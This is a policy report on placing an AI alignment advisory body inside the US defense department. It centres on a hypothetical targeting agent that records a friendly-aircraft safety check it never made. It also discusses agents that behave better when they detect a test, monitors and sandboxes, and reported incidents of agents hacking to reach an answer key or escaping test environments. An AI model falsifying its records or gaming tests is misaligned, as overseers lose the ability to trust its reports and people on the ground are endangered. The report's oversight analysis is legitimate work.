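| The agent's log is false | Analysis of failures that develop over many steps | Tools that watch an agent continuously and keep records others can verify |
| The agent continues after the data feed fails | Steerable models | Models that recognize their own uncertainty and stop to ask a person |
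| The agent may behave better when it detects a test | Predictive evaluation | Tests with sudden disruptions that an agent cannot easily game |
| Officers cannot correct the agent in time | Control during operation | Fast ways to steer or pause an agent, or take away its tools |

In another challenge, DARPA asks for a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what an agent can reach, and tells designers to assume that the agent inside may be untrustworthy. Because checking every action in advance would be too slow, DARPA suggests requiring approval beforehand only for high-stakes actions and checking the rest afterward. A check for friendly aircraft would surely belong in the high-stakes group.

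*Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on the alignment forum LessWrong, welcomed the program as a crucial step toward getting alignment research into government and military use. DARPA has also justified it in terms the department's leaders would accept, saying in the June launch announcement that it expected the research to speed up the adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies. An adviser could use the same argument for a repair that makes commanders more willing to trust an agent, but not for one that only delays its adoption.

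The work has started slowly. DARPA published the challenges about ten months after the Action Plan. In August the program's website, run by GovSignals, listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects (GovSignals' *About AI Forge*). Each project will last 12 months, so the first results are unlikely before the second half of 2027. Projects in the first round could receive up to $1.5 million each.

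The rules also keep these researchers away from the systems an alignment body would examine. DARPA restricts the projects to unclassified fundamental research and expects teams to release their results under open licenses. Federally funded research centers, which have cleared staff, cannot take part. A cleared body at DARPA could turn a classified failure into a question that a university can study. For the test case, it could leave out the details of the aircraft and the headquarters and ask why an agent that depends on an unreliable data source records checks it did not complete.

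DARPA plans to revise the challenges every six months. According to GovSignals, it added a fourth area for the second round, AI assurance, which includes how to justify continued trust in a system as conditions change. The advisers would face the same problem. Even if a university solved it within a year, a permanent office would still have to apply the solution to each new model.

### Why other offices might not act

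DARPA can show that a system has a fault, but it cannot order the office that owns the system to fix it. It also cannot order an office to adopt a technology that DARPA has successfully developed. In the early 1980s, DARPA began the work that led to the Predator drone, which became famous in Afghanistan about two decades later. Software can go from research to use much faster than an aircraft, but the offices that adopt it still need money, staff and a reason to change their plans.

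The agency also loses control of a technology after handing it over. DARPA counts the M16 rifle among its achievements, and its early trials of the rifle in Vietnam went well. The rifle's notorious malfunctions came later, after the Army changed the powder in the ammunition. If DARPA gave the Air Force a working monitor for the test-case agent, the Air Force could alter the monitor or switch it off to make the agent faster.

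DARPA's lack of authority has one advantage for an alignment body. Program managers may share logs more readily with researchers who cannot stop their programs, particularly if the researchers offer to help fix what they find. This matters most early on, when the researchers are still looking for problems. Managers have much less reason to cooperate once the researchers recommend a delay.

A director with strong support at the top can make up for some of this weakness. Tether recalled that Vice President Dick Cheney and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld spent five or six hours at DARPA in 2001 hearing about its work. When the department's budget officials later tried to take money from the agency, Tether said, Rumsfeld told them to leave it alone. Tether credited this support with keeping DARPA independent. But Rumsfeld was protecting DARPA's own projects, which is easier than making the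 Air Force change one of its projects on DARPA's advice. The protection also depended on one Secretary's personal opinion.

### The test case at DARPA

DARPA's experts might never hear about the battle-management exercise. They don't run a headquarters or routinely receive reports from one, so they would learn of it only through a contact in the command or because they had supplied some of the agent's software. If they did learn of it, they could ask the CDAO to order the release of the logs, or offer the headquarters technical help in exchange for them.

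The experts would be most useful after finding the false entries. They could copy the agent into a simulated headquarters, cut the data feed at random moments and count how often the agent still marks the check as complete. If it did so in 30 of 200 runs, they could report a 15 percent failure rate, which is harder to dismiss than one mismatch in a log. They could then repeat the trial on a newer model to see whether replacing the agent would solve the problem.

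They could also judge whether the retraining had worked. If the retrained agent made no false entries in 200 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Showing that the rate was below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 runs without a failure. Even then, the estimate would hold only if the agent behaved the same way in a real operation as in the simulation, which is doubtful for a model that can recognize a test. An independent monitor would therefore be worth having even after successful retraining, and DARPA could build a prototype.

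The DARPA director would have little reason to hold back the report, because the delay would affect someone else's program. But the director reports to the undersecretary for research and engineering, who is responsible for the schedule. The undersecretary would have the same conflict of interest as if their own staff had written the warning, although the evidence would be better. The undersecretary could put DARPA's monitor on Maven. If the Air Force owned the agent, however, the director could only offer the monitor to the service's acquisition executive, who could decline it because the budget had no money to maintain it.

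After a refusal, the experts could try to get the company that built the model to fix the problem. With the department's permission, they could publish an unclassified account of how agents falsify their own checks, and DARPA could add the question to the next AI Forge agenda. The company might then correct the fault for all its customers, civilian and military. That could take a year or more, and in the meantime the officers at the headquarters would keep approving targets based on checks the agent had not made.

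## Placing the body in the Chief Digital and AI Office

The CDAO could well have supplied the agent in the battle-management exercise, which DARPA's experts might never hear about. The office manages Maven and the War Data Platform, which Stanley calls the "single source of truth" for warfighting and intelligence. It also runs GenAI.mil and collects reports of AI use from across the department. Alignment advisers there would work for the same office as the engineers who install the models and store the logs.

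The CDAO also writes the department's AI policy. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, describes it as the office primarily responsible for overseeing how the department develops and deploys AI. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon moves AI office under R&D, raising fears it's 'demoting AI'*, it has authority over policy, research and procurement, which normally belong to three undersecretaries. Advisers inside the office could help turn a single finding into guidance for every service. They could also correct its lexicon, which defines alignment in a way that barely covers a falsified safety check.

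The drawback is that the office exists to speed up adoption. The CDAO's *Organization* page lists "beating bureaucracy" as half of the office's mission and describes its approach as "taking calculated risks" to deliver new technology. On the same page, the office also promises secure and responsible systems. Advisers would have to rely on that promise whenever it conflicted with a delivery date.

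### The office's changing place in the department

The CDAO's main predecessor, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, opened in 2018 under the department's chief information officer. In December 2021, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks ordered a successor that would report directly to the Deputy Secretary. She later said the aim was an "empowered" office, according to the Congressional Research Service. The new office, which combined the center with three other data and software groups, began work on February 1, 2022. The Department of Defense's *Memorandum on the Initial Operating Capability* (2022) gave its head the rank of principal staff assistant, one of the senior officials who advise the Secretary.

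The office then operated for almost three years without a finished charter. The DoD Inspector General found that the charter was still a draft in June 2024 and that other parts of the department therefore had no clear definition of the CDAO's responsibilities. That November, Hicks approved the final version, *DoD Directive 5105.89, Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2024).

Nine months later, on August 14, 2025, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved the office under Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, and gave Michael three months to recommend changes to the charter. An alignment body that drew its authority from the charter would have waited more than two years for a mandate, and the department would have begun reconsidering it within a year.

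Feinberg wrote that the move would unify AI strategy, development and implementation under one official and bring research closer to operations. The CDAO (2025) presented it as a way to carry out the White House's instruction to drive AI adoption in the department. A defense official told Breaking Defense that it would not add layers of review.

Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who led the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, thought the forces would take the move as a sign that AI was no longer a priority. Michael Horowitz, a former defense policy official, called it risky to demote AI when the department was already too slow to adopt it. Another former official was more ambivalent and said the move would be welcome if it meant AI had become a normal part of the department's work.

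Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's second-ranking official, answered the critics in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). He said the move had made AI "more prominent" and let staff concentrate on delivering tools because the CDAO no longer had to maintain its own business office. His account is plausible, since the January strategy gave the CDAO a central role in all seven pace-setting projects. But both sides were arguing about how to field AI faster. For an alignment body, the important change was that the CDAO's head no longer reported directly to the Deputy Secretary.

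When the department renamed the office in November 2026, Stanley said it had "moved beyond experimental prototypes", according to Newsroom America. Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that some experts consider the term "super intelligence" more aspirational than accurate. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems that surpass human-level general intelligence. Advisers who warn about "super intelligence" will therefore have to say whether they mean a future system or the chatbot that a headquarters already uses.

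The changes to the office's staff matter more than the name. Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm to Vincent who was directing Maven. An anonymous source said Army Colonel Molly Solsbury no longer held the post and several other senior positions were unfilled. If the test-case agent ran on Maven, the program's director would be one of the first people an adviser needed to persuade.

### GAO's findings on Responsible AI

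The CDAO already has a safety staff, and that staff's experience is the best available evidence of how an alignment body would fare there. The department's 2022 Responsible AI plan contains 64 tasks. The CDAO provides guidance and tools, and the military services and defense agencies do most of the work with their own people.

The CDAO's Responsible AI Division is the unit most like an alignment body. Officials told GAO that the division was supposed to build trust in AI through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring while streamlining policy and regulatory barriers. The same small staff therefore had to both check AI systems and remove obstacles to their use. A separate policy branch compares particular uses of AI with existing policy to find gaps and safety problems.

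A 2023 memo authorized ten Responsible AI posts, including one for an AI ethicist. By February 2026 the CDAO had filled three. Its officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the others while the office restructured after its move under the undersecretary. In April 2026, the CDAO's records listed 29 of the 64 tasks as incomplete.

The department also has a Responsible AI Working Council, where officials from different services and agencies are supposed to solve shared problems. It did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed competing work, including a generative AI toolkit and a government-wide risk management effort. Both were safety work, which suggests that the staff was too small to do everything at once. In the meantime, the Joint Staff had trouble coordinating its share of the 2022 plan, and the Air Force struggled to learn from other services while it set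 up its own oversight. The council has resumed meeting, but it still has no charter that defines roles or how often it must meet, and GAO warned that it could lapse again.

To see how the safeguards worked in practice, GAO surveyed ten parts of the department between June 12 and August 14, 2025, and asked each about one use of AI. The ten were the five military services, two intelligence agencies, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. The uses included automatic target recognition and AI agents. Nine of the ten had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or had begun to. The answers about the systems themselves were less reassuring:

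| Question about the selected use | Answers from the ten respondents |
|---|---|
| Did any of its requirements match the Responsible AI program's main tenets? | Four said none did |
| Will someone monitor its outputs continuously after fielding? | Seven said yes; three did not know |
| Has the office identified operational risks? | Six said yes; four said no |

The answers on monitoring are most relevant to the test case, because officers would probably discover the false entries only if someone kept comparing the agent's log with the data feed's log. Two of the written comments describe problems that alignment advisers would face. The Marine Corps said that Responsible AI tools were not available in classified settings, and the Air Force said that companies' proprietary models revealed too little about their data and algorithms.

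GAO acknowledged that ten uses cannot represent the whole department. CDAO officials had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026 and thought the true number was higher. The survey also closed on the day Feinberg moved the office and five months before Hegseth issued the AI strategy, although GAO updated its descriptions of the ten uses through March 2026. The survey therefore mostly reflects the department before the current push for speed.

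The council stopped meeting while the CDAO still reported to the Deputy Secretary and started again in the month the office moved, so neither the move nor the strategy can have caused the gap. The vacancies are more clearly connected to the reorganization, because officials gave it as the reason for not hiring. In both cases, GAO found that the CDAO had neglected a safety program, and GAO's published findings do not include a case of a manager suppressing a warning.

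GAO recommended that the CDAO give the council a charter and address the division's staffing needs. The department agreed to both in an email, but GAO has not yet confirmed any action. The department has been slow to act on similar advice. It only partly agreed with GAO's earlier recommendation to define and identify its AI workforce, and that recommendation was still open in May 2026. GAO now suggests that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out the earlier recommendations.

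### The assessment team that Congress required

Section 1533 of the defense law for fiscal year 2026 gave the CDAO a larger role in AI safety (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533*, 2025). A team led by the head of the CDAO must write a standard framework for assessing current AI models and guidelines for judging future ones. The framework must include performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements, documentation rules, and compliance with ethical principles. The team must also decide how demanding an assessment should be, based on the risk of each use.

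The department has four years to do this work before the team's authority ends:

| Deadline | What the law requires |
|---|---|
| June 1, 2026 | The Secretary sets up the team |
| January 1, 2027 | The Secretary chooses offices to lead on different areas of AI use |
| June 1, 2027 | The team finishes the framework |
| January 1, 2028 | The Secretary finishes assessing the department's major AI systems |
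| December 31, 2030 | The team ends, and another office takes over its duties |

The department seems to have missed the first deadline, since Kane and Chaudhry could find no sign of the team in August. The law requires the Secretary to brief Congress within 30 days of completing each step, and Basumallik and colleagues see these briefings as a useful chance for lawmakers to ask questions. But because the duty begins only when a step is completed, the department would not owe Congress the first briefing if it never set up the team.

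The framework could still be valuable to an alignment body. None of the required elements directly covers whether a system pursues its intended objective, but the team may add any element it considers appropriate. Alignment advisers could therefore propose a rule requiring testers to compare an agent's records with those of a separate system, and Congress would not need to pass a new law. The team includes the acquisition executives of the Army, Navy and Air Force, so the officials who buy most weapons would help write the rule and could not easily claim to be surprised by it.

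Congress left some key terms undefined. For example, it did not explain how to measure "ultimate use case-based risk", and Basumallik and colleagues argue that such vagueness will make it hard for lawmakers to tell whether the team is succeeding. It is also unclear how the team's guidelines will fit with the faster procurement process that Trump ordered in June. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, expects that the department's tolerance for risk could lead it to apply the framework with less concern for safety than the law suggests. The law leaves room for this because the team's stated purpose includes enabling the "rapid development or procurement" of AI models.

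The largest gap is in the definition of a major AI system. Such a system must have at least 500 users, be past the testing stage, and be connected to an information system whose failure would do serious harm. A minimum number of users is reasonable because the office lacks the staff to examine hundreds of AI uses in detail.

The number of users is a poor measure of danger. A special operations headquarters might give the department's most capable model to 30 planners, and their decisions could matter more than those of 10,000 people who use a chatbot to draft emails. Basumallik and colleagues think it is plausible that some of the most powerful systems will be available to only a few people, and they recommend that Congress ask how the department will assess those systems.

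The result may also depend on what counts as one system. Maven has more than 50,000 users, so it would easily pass the 500-user threshold. But the law distinguishes an AI system from the information system into which the department integrates it, so an agent that 40 officers use inside Maven could count as a separate system and fall below the threshold. If the assessors examined only Maven as a whole, they might never open the agent's log. An alignment body inside the CDAO could examine the small systems that the law leaves out, but it would need written permission, because the office's managers could cite the 500-user rule as a reason to spend the time elsewhere.

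### Safety staff inside an adoption office

The best argument for putting the advisers in the CDAO is that they could find faults early, when they are easier to fix. Stanley told Congress that Project Maven succeeded because its engineers worked directly with intelligence analysts and built tools around how the analysts made decisions. An alignment adviser on such a team might notice at the design stage that the agent writes its own record of each safety check. The engineers could then have separate software write the record, which might take a few days. If an outside inspector found the same flaw after the exercise, fixing it would account for a large part of the four-month delay.

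The advisers could also learn which faults recur. If ten of the more than 60,000 agents on GenAI.mil recorded checks they had not completed, advisers with access to the whole collection could find out whether the ten shared a model, a set of instructions or a piece of software. The inventory of 378 uses would not help much, since it must group thousands of agents under a few entries. The advisers would need the CDAO to keep a list of individual agents, and they would be well placed to ask for one.

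Supporters can add that safety serves the office's mission. The 2022 plan justifies Responsible AI on the grounds that people adopt systems sooner when they trust them. That gives the head of the CDAO a reason to welcome a warning about a tool that operators find unreliable, because they might stop using it. The argument is weaker when operators trust a tool too much. In the test case, the false record makes the agent look dependable, and correcting it would probably make officers use the agent less, at least for a while.

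Critics can object that the CDAO's managers would control the advisers' budget and decide whether to renew their posts. Superiors judge those managers by monthly figures, which would worsen if an adviser delayed a pace-setting project. Advisers may avoid difficult cases without anyone telling them to, since they will need the same colleagues' help on the next project.

The CDAO would also be examining its own products. It manages Maven and GenAI.mil, and Section 1533 makes its head both the leader of the assessment team and the official in charge of standards for AI in business systems. Even if the CDAO examined its own work honestly, other offices might doubt a good result. And if it fielded a system that its own advisers had rejected, it would have to explain why to Congress.

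An alignment body could also shrink without anyone ordering a cut. When Hegseth reduced the testing office, he had to sign an order, and lawmakers could object to it. The CDAO reached a similar shortfall in its Responsible AI Division by leaving seven of ten posts empty. It could likewise announce ten expert positions for an alignment body and fill only three. A law could prevent this by requiring the CDAO to report vacancies to Congress every quarter, or by letting another agency employ the experts and lend them to the office.

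Lending the experts to the CDAO may work better than making them permanent staff. They would work in the office and have access to its logs, but someone outside it would decide their pay and promotion. Program managers might trust them a little less than they would trust permanent colleagues. A new superior could still send them back, but their employer would know it had happened.

### The test case in the CDAO

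Suppose Stanley hires a few cleared alignment experts and lets them examine any agent the CDAO supplies. The battle-management agent belongs to Agent Network, the pace-setting project that the office launched with Indo-Pacific Command. The CDAO expects the project to deploy its first targeting agents within a year of launch, so the hypothetical exercise is close to the office's real plans.

The experts would probably hear about the exercise before it began, because CDAO engineers would be preparing the software. If the agent runs on Maven, its log is already on a platform the office manages, and the data feed's log may be on the War Data Platform. The experts would not have to persuade any headquarters to hand over the logs. A short program could compare the two logs every night, and an expert might find the false entries on the second day of the exercise.

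The expert could then run the same program on other agents built with the same model. Suppose the expert found similar entries in two logistics agents, which had recorded fuel deliveries as confirmed when the supplier's system was offline. A program manager could call one false record an accident of the exercise, but would find it much harder to say that about false records from three agents in different jobs.

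The manager of the agent project would hear the news first, might work down the hall, and would have to put the delay in the next monthly report. The manager would probably agree that the entries were wrong, add them to a list of known issues, and promise a repair in the next version, rather than refuse outright. That could be a good answer for a spelling error in a menu, but with a missing check on friendly aircraft, it would leave officers relying on the record until the next version arrived, and nobody outside the office might know that the expert had raised the matter.

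If the expert took the finding to Stanley, he could order the monitor for Maven himself, sooner than any other host could arrange it. He could also have Maven display a notice beside each proposal for which the feed had failed, telling the officer that nobody had confirmed the position of friendly aircraft. Adding the notice would take much less time than retraining the model, and it would inform the people with the most reason to care. It would probably also slow them down, which would show in measurements of the project's operating speed.

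Stanley, the CDAO's head, would have less power if the Air Force had bought the agent. The CDAO could issue guidance against letting agents certify their own checks, and Stanley could take the finding to the Responsible AI council or to the assessment team, which includes the Air Force's acquisition executive. But neither group can stop a program. If the department still had not set up the team and the council had no meeting scheduled, the expert would have to call the Air Force's own Responsible AI staff and ask for help.

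If Stanley decided to field the agent without a monitor or a notice, the expert would have to go to Michael, who is responsible for the same schedule, before reaching the Deputy Secretary. Both Stanley and Michael have to report on the project's speed. Before the move in August 2025, if the head of the CDAO overruled an expert, the expert's next step was the Deputy Secretary, who could stop any program in the department.

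## Would the department act on a loss-of-control warning?

Wherever the advisory body sits, its warning goes to an official who can delay the agent but usually has a reason not to. That official might not believe that an AI system could slip out of its operators' control, or might believe it but still think that the forces cannot wait four months. The warning might also never reach the official if the people who see the fault first expect trouble for reporting it. A better demonstration can persuade a skeptic, but it doesn't protect a program manager who would lose a budget by speaking up.

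### The dispute with Anthropic

The department's leaders have already heard one detailed argument that a model was not reliable enough for a military use. It came from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the dispute went to court. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounted the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the CDAO awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the department ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That fall, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two.

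From December to early March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Undersecretary Michael argued by email and traded draft contract terms. Amodei's case against autonomous weapons was that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given how harmful a mistake could be. He said the proposed limits reflected what the company knew about its models' "edge cases, and failure modes". His case against surveillance was mostly legal, since AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing statutes did not anticipate.

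Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. By an account that the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, the department would label the company a supply chain risk, which lets the government exclude a supplier over dangers such as spying or sabotage, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply. Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered every agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth imposed the label.

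Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* gives the history of the Washington case, which was still open in November.

| Date in 2026 | Court | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| April 8 | Appeals court in Washington | The judges declined to suspend the label during the case |
| August 27 | Federal district court in California | Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims |
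| September 25 | Appeals court in Washington | The judges upheld the label, 2–1 |
| October 13 | Appeals court in Washington | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

Judge Lin found that the government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions Anthropic was challenging. The government had also abandoned its main technical claim, that Anthropic kept a hidden way into its models after delivery, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that the department could not trust a company that criticized it in the press, and Lin ruled that punishing Anthropic for that criticism was unconstitutional retaliation. Lin also noted that although the department had cast Anthropic as a saboteur, it kept negotiating with the company immediately after announcing the ban.

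The appeals court applied a different law, and its majority saw a real danger. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work the department considered authorized (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority held that a company can be a supply chain risk without any hostile motive, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had been concerned with deception by "nefarious actors". CCIA, a technology trade group, supported Anthropic in court and calls the ruling a troubling precedent. Morse expects the full court to rehear the case, because that court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since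 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

The department's side has a good argument even if Anthropic is not a saboteur. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when the supplier of an essential AI system keeps control over lawful military uses. A commander who plans an operation around a model needs to know that it will still work during the operation. Anthropic answered that its limits existed only in the contract, and Lin accepted this. The company could not enforce the limits technically or see how the department used the model.

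This dispute was about who decides, so it is weak evidence of how the department would treat a technical finding. Amodei wanted the company to set a permanent limit. An alignment adviser would report a fault, propose a repair and leave the decision to officials, so Hegseth's complaint about a veto would not apply. Amodei was also campaigning in public on the same issues, and describing a general weakness of the model rather than a failure testers had found in a particular system. Still, Michael spent three months on the argument.

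The dispute suggests that disbelief may not be the main obstacle. Hegseth called the concerns understandable but still rejected the limits. At a May hearing covered in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Katsas said "the model is still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Both judges thought this weakness, which Anthropic itself had pointed out, could help justify the label. The department signed agreements with eight other suppliers that month despite the same weakness.

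### What officials believe about losing control

The best evidence on belief is a survey of current and former national security professionals. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, invited 350 people through professional networks and received 111 completed responses between April 30 and July 15. Of the respondents, 87 percent were current or former US government staff, and nearly half of those had served in the Defense Department. Respondents included retired generals and former undersecretaries.

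| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | The median was 33 percent; the middle half ranged from 15 to 75 percent |
| Would reliable warning signs come before AI with human-level general abilities? | 39 percent were confident; 39 percent were skeptical |
| Could operators regain control of an AI system that exceeded its scope in cyberspace? (42 respondents, mostly cyber specialists) | None were highly confident; 28 percent were somewhat confident; 48 percent said it depends entirely on implementation; 26 percent were not confident or thought it might be impossible |
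| Does the risk of an AI catastrophe exceed the level you would accept? (56 respondents who gave figures for both) | 45 percent put it above their limit, 16 percent in the same range and 39 percent below |

The respondents were more worried than the department's strategy would suggest. Of them, 87 percent put the chance of AI operating outside human control at 10 percent or higher. But they were not a random sample. The Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, paid for the work, and people who already cared about AI risk were probably more likely to accept an invitation. The phrase "outside human control" could also cover both an AI system that escapes and staff who gradually stop checking its work.

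The respondents also tended to share Anthropic's concerns. Fifty-six percent supported a ban on lethal autonomy without human authorization, and 52 percent supported a ban on AI in mass surveillance. These bans are close to the two limits that Hegseth refused.

Being believed does not help an adviser much if the department has no procedure for acting on the warning. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that respondents knew of no institutional mechanism to respond to a sign that people were losing control of an AI system. This finding comes from written comments by what they call a smaller group, so it is hard to know how many would agree. It is consistent with the department's missing assessment team and idle working council.

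Mauro (2026) notes in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* that the survey closed just before its subject became less hypothetical. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test. The agents were after an answer key, according to the National Interest's *When It Comes to AI, Why Is ‘Out of Control’ the Goal?* (2026). In the following two weeks, Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute also disclosed incidents, and Wired reported that a model from the Chinese company Moonshot had escaped its test environment. Anthropic's models believed their instructions, which said they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models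 had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. The test-case agent makes a similar mistake when it carries on after its data feed has failed.

Officials did respond. Members of a House homeland security subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported on August 5 that the White House was preparing secret safety measures with AI companies and that lawmakers had criticized its approach as "ad-hoc". Secrecy may be sensible if the measures describe weaknesses that attackers could use, but it also prevents outsiders from knowing whether the measures cover military systems.

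In June, before the incidents, Undersecretary Michael was concerned that companies were releasing models that could serve as cyber weapons, and said they had a responsibility "to be careful and thoughtful" (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). His concern is a reason to think he would take a warning about a dangerous model seriously. But he placed the responsibility on the companies, which cannot see how an agent behaves in a classified headquarters.

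### Whether the department can afford a delay

In wartime, an official may accept the finding and still decide that troops need the tool now. The official could already cite the strategy's sentence on "imperfect alignment" as justification. The April ruling against Anthropic was also based partly on war. The appeals court weighed one company's financial losses against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a conflict, and left the label in place.

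The strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed about 120 children, is the most serious case in which people reportedly ignored warnings under that pressure. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). According to The Next Web, Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that Anthropic did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. The department had not published its findings by November 26.

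None of the reported causes is an AI system pursuing the wrong objective. Outdated intelligence could lead even a perfectly aligned system to rank an old target just as confidently. Minab is therefore poor evidence about loss-of-control warnings in particular, but better evidence about whether any warning can stop a fast-moving operation. The campaign's first day averaged about one target every 86 seconds. Many teams would have worked in parallel, but an analyst who doubted one target would have had little time to find someone who could remove it from the list.

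The missing findings matter because an adviser would want to know who gave the warnings, who received them, and whether the recipient could have stopped the strike. If a powerful official overruled the warnings, a new advisory body might be overruled too. If the warnings never got past a junior officer, giving the body direct access to a senior official could help.

Congress has also had trouble learning how the department checks its AI. In a July letter to Hegseth, Senator Warren (2026) wrote that the department had given no meaningful details of its testing and safeguards, and asked how it validates AI-generated targeting information. She also complained that the department cited the number of employees using AI as evidence of success when it announced its agreements with eight companies.

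But the department can tolerate delays when it accepts the reason for them. Grok arrived late, and the pace-setting projects missed their July deadline. In the strongest example, the Anthropic dispute, the department decided to remove Claude from its systems, with up to six months for the changeover, at the start of a war in which its commanders were using Claude to rank targets. That was a bigger disruption than the four-month repair in the test case, and Hegseth accepted it in a dispute over who controls the department's tools.

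An adviser could appeal to Hegseth's objection to a company deciding what the military may do with a model. The test-case agent also takes a decision away from officers when it marks a check as complete without making it, so he might object to that as well.

### Who gains by passing a warning on

In the test case, several people could notice the false entries before the adviser does, including an officer at the headquarters, a CDAO engineer and someone at the company that built the model. Few of them would gain anything by reporting them. The officer might lose a useful tool, and the engineer's project would miss its deadline.

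The department's treatment of its existing critics is not encouraging. It has cut its operational testing office, left most of its Responsible AI posts empty and dropped JASON's contract, although nobody has shown that any of these decisions was a punishment. Still, an ambitious official would probably not see safety work as a route to promotion. One respondent to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' survey wrote that the military's tolerance for a failed program is "almost zero", which gives managers another reason to keep quiet about a fault until they have fixed it.

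The Anthropic case makes it look safer for a company not to raise concerns. Hegseth told Amodei that the department could choose among vendors who had never raised such concerns, so a supplier that wants to keep its contract could decide not to raise them either. The appeals court's ruling may add to this caution. Henderson warned that, on the majority's reading, a contractor poses a supply chain risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce limits that the department finds unreasonable. If the company that built the test-case agent offered a version that refuses to propose targets while the data feed is down, its lawyers might ask whether the department could call that refusal manipulation.

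They would probably be too cautious. The majority was considering a company that had insisted on limits over the customer's objection, whereas this company would be offering a repair that the department could decline. But the threat of losing contracts can deter a company even if it would win in court. Anthropic said the label put hundreds of millions of dollars or more in contracts at risk.

Republican Senator Jim Banks and Democratic Senator Kirsten Gillibrand have proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which would set reporting rules for companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more with the department, Vincent reported in October. The companies would have to disclose past cases in which their models evaded safeguards or acted without prompting. They would also have to report security incidents, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours, and other serious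 vulnerabilities or worrying behavior within seven days. Every 90 days, they would have to certify that their information was still accurate.

This would give companies more reason to speak up, because keeping quiet would break a rule. It would also give the department a steady supply of examples from civilian use, so an adviser who found a false log entry could check whether other customers had seen the same thing. Banks told Vincent that the aim was to stop insider threats and protect America's lead in AI. A safety measure may attract more votes if senators can also defend it as counterintelligence.

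The bill has two gaps that would matter in the test case. First, the seven days begin when the company discovers that a problem is "material", so the company largely decides when they start. Second, a company can report only what it knows. In the national security version of Claude, a monitor scores the risk of each prompt but does not send the scores to Anthropic, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. If the test-case agent ran on a similar model, its developer might never learn about the false entries, and only someone inside the department could report them.

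The bill was still a proposal in October. If it became law, the Secretary would have 180 days to write the rules, so even if it passed by the end of 2026, they might not be ready until about the end of June 2027.

### Calling the fault a reliability problem

An adviser might avoid much of this resistance by reporting that the agent is unreliable, without mentioning alignment or loss of control. Soldiers care a great deal about whether equipment works, so a commander who dismisses a theory about an AI system's goals will still want to know that a targeting tool skips its safety check. CNAS gives this argument some support, writing that many national security uses will have almost no tolerance for unreliability and that the advantage will go to whoever can deploy systems they trust. The President's June memorandum also requires reliable AI, so the adviser would be asking for something the department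 has orders to provide.

Amodei made a version of this argument and lost. But he wanted a standing ban on a whole class of uses, and no commander could test or revise that ban. A request to add a monitor to one agent is much easier to accept.

The larger difficulty is that officials who hear the word "unreliable" usually run more trials and count the failures, which works for a radio or an engine but could miss this agent's fault. If the data feed failed during one proposal in 500, testers who watched 200 proposals would have about a 67 percent chance of seeing no failure (0.998^200). When the feed did fail, the agent would record a completed check, so testers who relied on its log would count the failure as a success.

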